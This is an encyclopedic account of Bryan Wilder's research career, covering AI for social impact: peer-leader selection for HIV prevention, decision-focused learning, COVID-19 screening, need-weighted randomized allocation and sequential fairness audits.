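# Bryan Wilder: career and research from USC and Harvard to Carnegie Mellon

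## Education and training, 2011 to 2022

Bryan Wilder is an assistant professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. On his website, he describes his subject as the foundations of machine learning in social, policy and healthcare settings. His work often involves working out whom a program should help and testing the answer with governments, nonprofits and health systems.

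### Central Florida and Santa Fe

Wilder studied computer science, with a minor in mathematics, at the University of Central Florida (UCF) in Orlando from 2011 to 2015. He first did research in the summer of 2013 at the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Its undergraduate program lasts ten weeks, and each student carries out a project with the institute's researchers, according to its *SFI Summer programs* (2022). Laura Fortunato and Anne Kandler mentored Wilder in studying cultural evolution, or how beliefs, skills and customs pass between people and how the mix of them in a population changes.

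Researchers in this field seldom know who learned what from whom. Usually they have only counts, such as how common each style of pottery was at a few dates, and they try to infer individual behavior from them. Wilder and his mentors simulated populations in which they already knew how people learned. Each simulated person carried one of five variants of a trait and copied it from a parent, from someone of the same age, from an older person who was not a parent, or from anyone at all. Wilder's closing talk, summarized in the Santa Fe Institute's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates Final Presentation* (2013), was about when the counts alone would be enough to identify the type of copying, which under many conditions they were not.

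The full results appeared four years later. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) found that a snapshot of a population reveals little about how its members learn. Measures of change over time, such as the average time one variant stays the most common, are more informative, but mainly where people copy often and make frequent errors. Even then, copying parents was hard to distinguish from copying other elders, as was copying peers from copying anyone. They advised researchers to use such data to rule out explanations, since several will usually fit. Wilder worked with Kandler on the code and the analysis, while Kandler and Fortunato designed the study and wrote the paper.

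In a companion paper, *Inference of Cultural Transmission Modes Based on Incomplete Information*, Wilder and Kandler (2015) examined a more realistic case, in which a researcher knows the most common variant at only some of 200 time steps. They measured how far the results of any two routes overlapped, on a scale from zero, where the data can separate the routes, to one, where they cannot. Most pairs could be separated with a complete record, but Wilder and Kandler warned researchers not to expect this with infrequent observations. Wilder still described the puzzle in much the same way during his doctorate, in a *Grad student profile* from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS: "there are a lot of things that could have produced those observations."

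Back at UCF, he turned to social networks and wrote an honors thesis under the computer scientist Gita Sukthankar. Its test problem was influence maximization, the problem of choosing a limited number of people in a network so that information starting with them reaches as many others as possible. Under the standard models of how information spreads, no known method solves this exactly in reasonable time for every large network. The usual approximation adds one person at a time, choosing whoever increases the expected reach most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible reach, but it requires simulating the spread repeatedly.

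In *Sparsification of Social Networks Using Random Walks*, Wilder (2015) proposed removing most of the ties in the network before the search begins. His method considers a walker who moves at random from person to person. In a network with |E| ties, the walker's long-run share of time at person i is d(i)/2|E|, where d(i) is the number of ties that i has. The algorithm chooses the ties to keep so that these shares change as little as possible. It adds ties one by one and measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Wilder proved that this procedure finds the best possible set of ties for this objective.

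He tried the method on Enron's email network of 36,692 people. With 500 ties, two existing search methods picked 50 starting people as good as those they picked with the full network, and they ran 13 to 35 times faster. He always scored the chosen people on the full network, which is the fair test. On a smaller network of physicists who had written papers together, a cruder rule that keeps the ties between well-connected people did somewhat better than his. He also ran a very slow search method on the physicists' network of more than 15,000 people in under an hour, where earlier researchers had needed over a day for 128 people. He could not compute the true reach of the people this method chose, so the gain in speed is clear, but the quality of the answer is a reasonable guess. UCF gave the thesis its Outstanding Thesis Award for science and engineering.

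In 2015, Wilder also published two papers with Kenneth Stanley, who worked on evolutionary computation at UCF. In *Altruists Proliferate Even At A Selective Disadvantage Within Their Own Niche*, Wilder and Stanley found that if a population divides into separate ecological niches, altruism, or behavior that helps others at a cost to the individual, can take hold in a steady fraction of species even when it is a handicap inside every niche. The other paper dealt with evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variation. Neither paper has much to do with public health, but in the thesis Wilder singled out Stanley, along with Sukthankar and Kandler, as mentors who taught him how to do research.

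### Milind Tambe and the USC center

In 2015 Wilder began a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) with Milind Tambe, who remained his adviser throughout. Tambe had worked in AI for more than thirty years, much of it on security. *AI For A Better Tomorrow* (Tillmann, 2016) describes how Tambe's group wrote algorithms that randomize park rangers' schedules to combat poaching, and used related methods at Los Angeles International Airport, for the Port of New York and to assign air marshals to flights. By the time Wilder arrived, Tambe was moving toward health and social services, a field now called AI for social impact. Research in this field uses AI on problems of health, welfare or public policy, usually with a government or nonprofit partner. Wilder told Harvard SEAS that he joined the lab because he wanted research with a direct application. The project on HIV prevention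 among homeless youth attracted him because he could visit the drop-in centers and talk to the social workers.

That project had grown out of a meeting at USC in October 2013, which the schools of social work and engineering held for faculty curious about each other's fields. At the meeting, Tambe met Eric Rice, a professor of social work who shared his interest in how influence travels through social networks. Their collaboration led to the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which the university approved in September 2016. The center's history describes it as the first in the world to join AI with social work, while its *Vision Statement* (2019) describes it as one of the first, if not the first.

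The center started with seven scholars, four from engineering and three from social work, and with Tambe and Rice as co-directors. In *Mission Statement*, Rice and Tambe (2017) wrote that AI brings new technologies, while social work brings an understanding of human behavior and how to intervene in it. Rice gave a practical motive for the collaboration in an article from the USC Suzanne Dworak-Peck School of Social Work, saying that computer scientists had tools his field lacked and that his field had a deep understanding of human problems.

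For a doctoral student, this meant working from the start of the project with people who knew the clients. As a result, Rice coauthored a dozen of the papers on Wilder's curriculum vitae, in social work and medical journals as well as at computer science conferences.

### Harvard and the dissertation

Tambe then left USC for Harvard, where he took a chair in computer science and became director of the Center for Research on Computation and Society, according to Harvard SEAS. Wilder also moved to Harvard. He was a doctoral candidate at USC from 2015 to 2019 and at Harvard from 2019 to 2021, and his doctorate is from Harvard.

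He interned with Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, in the summer of 2019. Horvitz had been a guest at the launch of the USC center in 2016. The three published *Learning to Complement Humans* in 2020, and Wilder has since returned to its subject, human-AI complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together make better decisions than either does alone.

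Wilder defended his dissertation, *AI for Population Health: Melding Data and Algorithms on Networks*, in June 2021. In the abstract, he observes that health depends on social factors and individual behavior that are hard to measure (Wilder, 2021). He argues that to make a difference, computational methods must therefore cover the whole process: gathering data that are costly to collect, learning models from them, and deciding how to allocate limited resources. The subtitle refers to combining these steps, which computer scientists often study separately. Wilder developed the methods through collaborations on HIV prevention, tuberculosis treatment and the response to COVID-19.

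In most of these projects, a service has few places and poor data about the people who might fill them, and somebody has to choose whom to help. Health workers in India, for example, cannot check regularly on every tuberculosis patient during a six-month course of antibiotics. Ranking patients by risk can misdirect extra visits, because the patient at highest risk is not always the one the visits would help most. Finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the treatment effect, which is the difference a program or treatment makes to an outcome compared with not receiving it. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the extra visits and Y(0) the outcome without them, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can observe both for the same patient. Researchers can estimate the average effect over many people, most reliably with a randomized trial, which assigns people or groups to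 a treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. When a service has few places, however, random assignment will sometimes pass over a person in great need.

### The fellowship year

From 2021 to 2022 Wilder held a Schmidt Science Fellowship, which lets new PhDs in the sciences work in a field other than the one they trained in. He divided it between Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and the Harvard T. H. Chan School of Public Health. At Harvard, according to Schmidt Science Fellows, he worked in the Chan Lab, where he used large administrative and cohort datasets to study the roots of health disparities and to look for points at which a program could intervene. (Cohort data follow the same people over time.)

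Grace Chan, who leads the lab, works on maternal and child health in Ethiopia. The collaboration produced two papers in 2023, both with Wilder and Clara Pons-Duran as joint first authors. In one, the team developed models to predict which women in the Amhara region would attend antenatal care, the checkups before birth. In the other, they modeled the risk of preterm delivery in a rural area. A clinic can use such forecasts to identify which women to worry about. But a forecast of attendance does not show whether a visit from a health worker would bring a particular woman to her checkup, which is a question about treatment effects.

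Wilder joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in fall 2022, as the Harvard School of Public Health records on its page about him.

### Honors to 2022

Wilder received an Annenberg Fellowship from USC in 2015 and a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation in 2016, which paid for his studies. In 2021 he received the Siebel Scholar award, which goes to graduate students near the end of their programs.

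He also won prizes for particular pieces of work. In 2018 he took second place in Doing Good with Good OR, a student competition for operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation) that benefits society. In 2019 he and three coauthors received an honorable mention for best paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Their paper was on combining neural networks with logical reasoning and was unrelated to health, which suggests that his standing among machine learning researchers did not rest on applications alone. In January 2021 the University of Chicago chose him as one of ten spotlight speakers in its Rising Stars in Data Science program, which showcases early-career researchers.

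Wilder's dissertation won the 2021 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. Wilder dates the news to January 2022. The dissertation also received an honorable mention for the doctoral dissertation award given jointly by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group (ACM SIGAI). Both organizations list the mention under the 2021 award, which went to Shibani Santurkar of MIT, but Wilder's website dates it to February 2024 and his curriculum vitae to 2024.

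In December 2022, a few months into his faculty post, Wilder was selected for an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy funds the fellowship, which supports younger academics who work on making AI benefit society.

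## Doctoral research with Milind Tambe, 2015 to 2021

The project with Eric Rice that had drawn Wilder to Tambe's lab trained homeless youths in Los Angeles to talk to their friends about HIV. Wilder also worked out, with Tambe and Bistra Dilkina, another computer scientist at USC, how to train a predictive model to improve the decisions based on its predictions.

### HIV prevention among homeless youth

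HIV is far more common among homeless youths in the United States than among youths with housing, according to Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth*. Drop-in centers, which offer these youths food and clothing, cannot train all of them in HIV prevention, so social workers train a few as peer leaders, who pass health advice to the people they know. Such programs have worked in many populations but failed in some, possibly because they chose the wrong leaders. The standard method is to pick the most popular people.

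But popular people often know each other, so their audiences overlap. Influence maximization, which Wilder had studied at UCF, accounts for this overlap. Let S be the set of leaders and f(S) the expected number of people who receive the message, leaders included. The task is to maximize f(S) subject to |S| ≤ k, where k is the number of leaders the center can train. To calculate f, researchers usually assume that each person who hears the message passes it to each contact with the same probability p.

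Suppose that three youths all know each other, two others know only each other, k is 2 and p is 0.5. The three in the trio have the most ties, with two each. If the center trains two of them, the third misses the message only when both fail to pass it on, which has a probability of 0.25, so the expected reach is 2.75 people. If the center instead trains one youth from each group, the leader in the trio reaches each friend with probability 0.625, either directly or through the other friend, and the leader in the pair reaches the fifth youth with probability 0.5. The expected reach is then 2 + 2(0.625) + 0.5 = 3.75, one more person for the same amount of training.

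A real center does not know who is friends with whom, or how readily friends talk about HIV. Two earlier algorithms from Tambe's group, HEALER and DOSIM, needed a map of the whole network, which takes days of interviews to make. DOSIM also needed hours on a high-performance computer. *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2018) presented CHANGE, a system that picks peer leaders from partial network data and runs in minutes on a laptop.

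CHANGE first chooses whom to interview. It picks a youth at random, records the friends that youth names, and picks one of them at random for the next interview. It repeats this with new random youths until the staff have interviewed about 20 percent of the participants. Interviewing friends helps because people with many friends are named more often, so a random friend tends to be better connected than a random person (the friendship paradox). In the pilot network, youths had 2.98 ties on average, while their friends had 4.04. Wilder had earlier designed an algorithm that followed long chains of friends, but the researchers could find only 53 percent of the friends whom youths named, so a chain of five or ten people would soon have broken.

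CHANGE then has to plan while p is unknown. It tries ten values, makes a plan for each, and calculates how well each plan would do if another value were true. Let g(pᵢ, pⱼ) be the reach of a plan made for pᵢ when the true value is pⱼ. CHANGE chooses the pᵢ whose lowest ratio g(pᵢ, pⱼ)/g(pⱼ, pⱼ) is highest, which limits the loss from a wrong guess. On two real networks of about 150 youths it chose 0.2, and the plan kept at least 88.7 percent of the achievable reach in one and 92.9 percent in the other. Guessing p precisely did not matter much here, since even the worst mismatch that Wilder and colleagues tabulated kept 81 percent.

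The last difficulty is that some invited youths never arrive, for example because they are arrested or have no money for the bus. Trainers take about four or five youths at a time. CHANGE chooses each group with the usual one-at-a-time approximation, but allows for the chance of absence. After each session, it plans the next group around those who came. Wilder and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39 percent, of the best possible expected reach. The proof assumes a known network and a known p, so it does not cover errors from partial interviews. In simulations on three real networks, CHANGE reached 70 to 88 percent as many youths as the same planner did with the full map.

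In a pilot of CHANGE with 64 youths, the researchers interviewed 12 to choose 10 leaders. A month after the pilot began, 80 percent of the youths who were not leaders said they had heard about HIV prevention from a peer in the study, compared with about 70 percent in the pilots of HEALER and DOSIM. Just 34 youths answered the follow-up survey, and Wilder and colleagues claimed only that CHANGE achieved a similar reach with far fewer interviews. In a separate feasibility study, youths' reports of their own friendships covered fewer than half of the ties reported by youths, staff and observers combined, but plans based on those self-reports alone still kept at least 87 percent of the achievable reach.

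### The Los Angeles trial

From September 2016 to October 2018, the team enrolled 713 youths aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centers to find out whether the program changed behavior. Each center ran all three arms of the study, at least six months apart so that new clients could replace earlier ones, for a total of nine deployments. In one arm CHANGE selected the peer leaders, in another the leaders were the youths with the most ties, and in an observation arm the researchers trained nobody. Leaders made up about 20 percent of each network in the two training arms. They attended a four-hour session on sexual health and communication, followed by seven weeks of short check-ins.

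Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) reported the results as odds ratios in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so a value below 1 means lower odds in the first group. These ratios compare each training arm's change over time with the change under observation only. For condomless anal sex, the ratio was 0.69 with CHANGE (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98) and 0.80 with popular leaders (0.55 to 1.17). The interval for popular leaders includes 1, so that result is compatible with no effect.

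The evidence on vaginal sex was weaker, with a ratio of 0.78 for CHANGE (0.57 to 1.05). HIV testing rose in every arm, and neither way of choosing leaders raised it further.

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth*, emphasized that risk behavior fell significantly in the CHANGE arm and not in the others. This does not establish that CHANGE beat the standard method, because each ratio compares an arm with the observation-only arm, and the two intervals mostly overlap. Two methods that work about equally well can easily produce one significant result and one nonsignificant result.

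Rice and colleagues did compare the two methods directly in their companion paper for public health researchers. Between the start and the one-month survey, condomless anal sex fell more with CHANGE than with popular leaders, with an odds ratio of 0.43 (0.19 to 0.97). They made this comparison post hoc, after the main analysis, and the interval only just excludes 1. The unadjusted counts also suggest that the difference was mostly one of timing:

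| Youths reporting condomless anal sex | Start | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHANGE | 69 of 253 (27%) | 31 of 171 (18%) | 27 of 154 (18%) |
| Most popular youths | 69 of 205 (34%) | 43 of 124 (35%) | 26 of 108 (24%) |
| Observation only | 54 of 251 (22%) | 37 of 176 (21%) | 36 of 152 (24%) |

Over three months, the share fell by almost 10 percentage points in both training arms. A faster effect would still be useful because homeless youths move often, and many will have left a center before a slower program has worked. Rice and colleagues make this argument, which supports CHANGE better than the claim that it changed more behavior overall.

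The design limits even this conclusion. The team assigned whole populations to arms because leaders would have spread the message to friends in a comparison group at the same center. But with only three populations in each arm and no randomization, something particular to one center in one season could look like an effect of the algorithm. The arms differed at the start in housing, sexual orientation and other characteristics, and the analysts could adjust only for what they had measured. The youths reported all behavioral outcomes themselves. The first 54 youths in the popularity arm also answered a differently worded question about condoms, which may have affected that arm's high starting figure.

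The study also had high dropout. The researchers reached 66.5 percent of participants at one month and 58.5 percent at three. Youths who missed both surveys were more likely to come from the popularity arm, and they tended to know less about HIV and visit the centers less often. Rice and colleagues replied that studies with better retention had followed more stable groups, such as new runaways who mostly went home, and that another study at drop-in centers had lost a similar share. That reasonably explains why so many left, but the youths who stayed in one arm may still have differed from those who stayed in another.

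It is also unclear how the program changed behavior. In *Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations*, DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues (2023), including Wilder, found that youths in both training arms began to discuss sexual health with more people. The increase did not differ significantly between the arms, and it did not explain the change in condomless sex. If CHANGE works by spreading conversations more widely, the study should have found some sign of that.

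Wilder has since summarized the trial, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, as showing that interventions planned this way significantly increased preventive behavior. The data support this for condomless anal sex when the intervention is compared with no program. It remains unclear whether using CHANGE is worth the extra effort for a center that could simply train its most popular clients.

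### Decision-focused learning

CHANGE plans without predicting how a message will spread, because no center has the data to predict it. When there is plenty of data, the usual practice has two stages: train a model to predict as accurately as possible, then feed its predictions to an algorithm that makes the decision. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) argued in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* that this trains the model for the wrong goal. They presented the paper at the AAAI conference in 2019, and Wilder later reused the word "melding" in the title of his dissertation.

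Decision-focused learning trains a model for the quality of the decisions made from its predictions. Suppose that a program has one place and two applicants, who would gain 10 and 9 from it. A model that predicts 6 and 5 is off by 4 on each, but the place still goes to the applicant who would gain more. If a second model predicts 9 and 9.5, its errors are much smaller, but the place goes to the wrong applicant. Anyone running the program should therefore prefer the first model, even though it is less accurate.

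Training is difficult because neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change in the model would improve the result, and a choice between two people usually provides no gradient. If the forecasts are 9 and 9.5, raising the lower one slightly doesn't change who gets the place, so it gives no information about how to improve the model.

Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe therefore relax the choice during training by letting the place be split, with a share x for the first applicant and 1 − x for the second. They subtract a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared shares from the predicted benefit. For forecasts a and b, the best share is then x = 1/2 + (a − b)/(4γ), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and forecasts of 9 and 9.5, x is 0.375, and the true benefit is 10(0.375) + 9(0.625) = 9.375. Raising a by 0.1 raises both x and the true benefit by 0.025. Training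 can follow this gradient, pushing a up and b down until the first applicant, who benefits more, gets the whole place.

The general method uses the chain rule. If ω stands for the model's internal settings, θ̂ for its predictions, x for the relaxed decision and f for the true value of that decision, then

df/dω = (df/dx) · (dx/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/dω).

The middle term, how the best decision changes with the predictions, is the hard one to calculate. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe obtained it by differentiating the equations that any optimal solution must satisfy. They proved that the penalty reduces the value of the solution to a linear problem by at most γD, where D is the largest squared distance between two permitted decisions. When the model is in use, the method drops the penalty and returns to whole rather than fractional decisions. They also adapted the method to problems with diminishing returns,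 including influence maximization, by treating each x as the probability of choosing an item.

They tested it on three problems, none of them in health. The first was a synthetic problem of choosing the advertising channels that would reach the most customers. With ten channels, a simple neural network reached 72.6 customers after decision-focused training and 45.6 after ordinary training. The second was to match scientific papers by predicting citations from their words. The best decision-focused network averaged 6.15 correct matches, and the best two-stage method averaged 3.66. In the third, the model predicted which actors were in which films from viewers' ratings alone, then picked ten films to cover as many actors as possible. The decision-focused network covered 29.8 actors, compared with 22.8 for the best two-stage model.

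The better decisions came from predictions that were bad by ordinary standards. On the advertising problem, the simple network's mean squared error was about 17 times higher with decision-focused training. A channel's total weight roughly measures how many customers it reaches. The true total was below 1 for most channels, but the network predicted at least 13 for every channel. It still got their relative importance almost right, which was enough to pick good channels.

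A clinic that also wanted to rely on the forecasts themselves could not use a model like this. The method also excludes models that do not learn from gradients, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Random forests tied with it on the advertising problem, where the data were good enough for near-perfect prediction. The method gained more on the other two problems because the data were poor and the model had to make errors somewhere.

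Later theory supports this reading. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that decision-focused training can do better than minimizing prediction error when the chosen type of model cannot represent the truth, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. If the model can represent the truth, decision-focused training can learn more slowly because it discards information that does not affect the decision. Minimizing prediction error is also easier to compute. Missing gradients are still a problem, and researchers keep proposing ways around them. *PolyStepOR* (2026), for instance, trains models by trying larger changes in the predictions and observing whether the decision improves.

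The strongest field evidence for decision-focused learning comes from a maternal health program in India, which Tambe studied with other colleagues and the nonprofit ARMMAN. The program sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, and health workers can telephone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 9,000 participants. In each of two groups of 3,000, an algorithm chose 300 women a week for calls, and a third group received no calls. The calls prevented 31 percent of the drop in listening when the algorithm used decision-focused learning, against 10 percent with two-stage training. Both groups received the same number of calls, so the trial tested decision-focused learning directly, whereas the HIV trial was not a direct test of CHANGE.

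*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of health behavior with 34,453 mothers. Women whom the decision-focused system had selected for calls used more calcium pills after birth than comparable women who received no calls (p = 0.041). The result for iron pills was less certain (p = 0.098). The survey had 23 questions, so one or two results at this level could be due to chance, and the trial had no two-stage group for comparison. The system as a whole served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in 2025.

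### COVID-19 testing

During the pandemic, Wilder joined Daniel Larremore of the University of Colorado Boulder, Michael Mina of Harvard and others to model how to screen people for COVID-19. Laboratory tests detected a larger share of infections than rapid tests, but they cost more and the results could take days. The team published its study in *Science Advances* in 2020. According to *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, a 2024 review, the study's main finding was that frequent testing and fast results matter more than a test's sensitivity.

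*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening*, by other researchers, illustrates the difference with simulations of a college of 5,000 students. With weekly screening using a test that detects 70 percent of infections, there were 1,840 infections over an 80-day semester. Weekly screening with a test that detects 90 percent reduced this to 1,118, while using the weaker test every three days reduced it to 379.

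Rapid tests later became widely available. When Schmidt Sciences asked Wilder how many lives he had saved, he said there was no way to know. He thought some of his group's COVID-19 modeling had helped in the move toward rapid testing, but said, "I certainly can't claim any individual credit for those policy changes."

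## Research and roles at Carnegie Mellon, 2022 to 2026

Wilder has been an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon since fall 2022. His curriculum vitae, which lists papers up to 2026, still gives that rank. He directs the Lab for AI and Social Impact, whose funders include Schmidt Sciences, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Army Research Office and the Engler Family Foundation.

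### Roles and fellowships

Wilder belongs to the AI team of the NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, whose researchers work with public health and emergency management agencies. Aarti Singh, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, directs the institute, and Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studies human decision-making, is co-director. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Who We Are*, Tambe is on the same team as Wilder, and the institute's partners include ARMMAN, the Indian nonprofit from the maternal health trials. In September 2023, Wilder announced that he would be a co-principal investigator of a CDC Center for Innovation at Carnegie Mellon.

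His main service role outside the university is with EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization). He was program co-chair of its conference in 2022, joined the executive committee in 2023 and now chairs the board of directors.

Schmidt Sciences' profile for his AI2050 fellowship, *Bryan Wilder*, describes a broad line of research on AI for equitable, data-driven decisions in high-stakes social settings. The fellowship helped pay for his work on randomized allocation and fairness audits. In spring 2025 he visited the Toulouse School of Economics, where he gave a seminar on machine learning that complements human decision-making.

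### Learning whether help works

When a service gives its few places to the neediest people, there is no comparable group that went without, which makes it hard to tell whether the help works. A randomized trial would provide such a group, but places would be assigned without regard to need.

To look for a compromise, Wilder worked with Pim Welle of the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The department serves 1.2 million people on a budget of more than $1 billion, and it already uses predictive models to decide who gets priority. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2025), Wilder and Welle proposed replacing the strict cutoff with a lottery in which needier people have better odds.

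Let X stand for what the service knows about a person, u(X) for a score of that person's need between 0 and 1, and p(X) for the probability of offering help. Y(1) and Y(0) are again the outcomes with and without help. The design affects the variance of the estimated average treatment effect through the average, over everyone, of

Var(Y(1)|X)/p(X) + Var(Y(0)|X)/(1 − p(X)).

The first term becomes large when few people of a given kind receive help, and the second when few go without it.

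The service does not know these variances before the program runs, so Wilder and Welle plan for the worst case, in which both are as large as possible, and minimize the average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p). The sum is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 11.1 at p = 0.9, where the comparison depends on the one person in ten who goes without help. A program with p = 0.9 therefore needs about 2.8 times as many people as one with p = 0.5 for an equally precise estimate.

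The service also sets two limits. The average of p(X)u(X) must be at least c, the minimum amount of need to be met, and the average of p(X) can be at most b, the share of people the service can help. Raising c moves the design from a plain lottery toward a strict ranking, and officials can choose any point between them.

Moving slightly away from strict ranking gains a lot of information. Lowering a needy person's chance of help, p, from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces 1/p + 1/(1 − p) from 101 to 11. In another example, half of all applicants have high need and there are places for half. If the service helps 80 percent of the high-need applicants and 20 percent of the others, the expression is 6.25 for both groups, so the study needs about 1.6 times as many people as an even lottery.

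To run the lottery, the method uses past applicants' characteristics to calculate a weight λ on meeting need and a price μ for each place. Each new applicant then gets the p that minimizes

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − λu(X)p + μp.

An applicant for whom λu(X) equals μ has a 50% chance, and the chance rises with need along an S-shaped curve. The service can calculate each applicant's chance separately, which suits programs where clients arrive continually. It can also keep its existing score of need.

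Wilder and Welle tested the designs on county records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people who had left jail. Models trained on part of each dataset predicted who would visit an emergency department at least four times in the next year, or return to jail within a year. Wilder and Welle used real data on people and their risks, but simulated the program's effect as a 10 percent reduction in bad outcomes.

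They measured targeting as the share of people headed for a bad outcome who would get help. When there were places for 15, 30 or 45 percent of people, their designs achieved 90 percent of the best possible targeting using about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a randomized trial with the same number of places. Two simpler formulas for favoring the needy came close to the optimal designs in only one of six cases.

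A service that allocates strictly by rank can still estimate its effect by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. But this method required 4 to 10 times as many people as a randomized trial, and it measures the effect only near the cutoff. Wilder and Welle also found that requiring similar targeting for Black and White residents added very little variance, though the two groups already had similar risk scores.

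Even a factor of 1.5 to 3 could be a problem for a small program. If a standard trial would need two years of applicants, these designs would need three to six, and by then the program might have changed.

Officials may also object to denying help to people at high risk for the sake of future evidence. Wilder and Welle accept that this reluctance may be justified, and they cite it as one reason trials are uncommon. Their method makes such denials rarer but does not eliminate them. In the example with two groups, one high-need applicant in five gets no place while some applicants with less need do. That is hard to defend if the service is known to work, but much easier if nobody knows, since a strict ranking could keep sending the neediest people to a useless program for years.

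Wilder and Welle take no position on whether a service should favor the people at highest risk or those who would benefit most. A service with good estimates of benefit could use those estimates for u(X). In a separate 2025 paper, Wilder and Vibhu Sharma, his former master's student, compared strategies for targeting help.

The paper with Welle received the exemplary paper award for the AI track at the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. Wilder has also worked on trial design with two of his doctoral students: Khurram Yamin, on experiments with a limited budget, and Santiago Cortes-Gomez, on trials with guaranteed treatment effects.

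### Auditing fairness by betting

Cortes-Gomez had earlier worked with Wilder on checking whether a system already in use treats two groups alike. One check is not enough, because companies retrain their models and the population changes. But an auditor who repeats an ordinary statistical test as data arrive will raise too many false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), by Chugg, Cortes-Gomez, Wilder and the Carnegie Mellon statistician Aaditya Ramdas, avoids this problem by turning the audit into a series of bets.

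The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system treats the groups alike on average. In each round she sees the system's outputs for one person from each group, Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁, both between 0 and 1. Before seeing them she chooses a number λ, whose sign reflects which group she expects to do better and whose size is the share of the stake she risks. Her stake is then multiplied by

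1 + λ(Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁).

If the claim is true, this factor has an expected value of 1 for any λ she chooses. A stake that grows large is therefore evidence against the claim, and she rejects the claim at the 5 percent level once the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

Suppose a lender's system approves or rejects loans, and the auditor always bets half her stake that the first group does better. If the system approves the applicant from the first group and rejects the one from the second, her stake grows by a factor of 1.5. The opposite result halves it, and two identical decisions leave it unchanged. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough to reject the claim. With one loss, she needs ten wins.

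A real auditor does not know in advance which group does better. Chugg and colleagues use a rule under which the auditor bets nothing in the first round, then adjusts λ based on the results so far, never risking more than half the stake.

The auditor may stop whenever she likes because nobody can profit on average from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the system is fair and she plans to stop as soon as her stake reaches 20, her expected stake is still at most 1, so her chance of reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm however long the audit runs. An ordinary 5 percent test gives that protection for only one look at a sample size fixed beforehand.

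The time needed to detect unfairness depends mostly on the gap Δ between the two groups' averages. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds grows no faster than (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)), where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. Halving the gap makes this bound a little over four times as large.

They compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap could arise by chance. They ran these tests on successive batches of credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests raised far too many false alarms, and with the correction they were slower. Betting kept false alarms within the permitted rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given false alarm rate. It also works on data that an organization collected for another purpose, if the auditor knows roughly how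 that sample differs from the population. The audit then takes longer. The paper was a spotlight presentation at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The test cannot show that a system is fair. If the stake stays near 1, the groups may be treated alike, or the gap may be too small to detect in the data so far. The test can also miss brief unfairness. But with enough data, it will reject the claim of fairness over a trivial gap, so Chugg and colleagues offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size.

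The auditor also has to choose what fairness means. A lender could approve both groups equally often and still reject more people in one group than in the other who would have repaid. Checking for this requires knowing who would have repaid, which is hard to learn about people who never got a loan. Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit can certify a system as fair while hiding problems with, for example, the source of its data.

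Researchers have since developed audits that a system can pass. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use two opposing bets. The auditor bets against the claim that the system performs well enough in every sizable subgroup, and against the claim that her search will eventually find a subgroup where it fails. If she wins the second bet, the system passes the audit. Passing is good evidence about the system as a whole only if her search would have found a failure that existed.

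*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a separate method that can also end in a verdict of compliance. The method often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the permitted limit, which is probably where a regulator would most want one.

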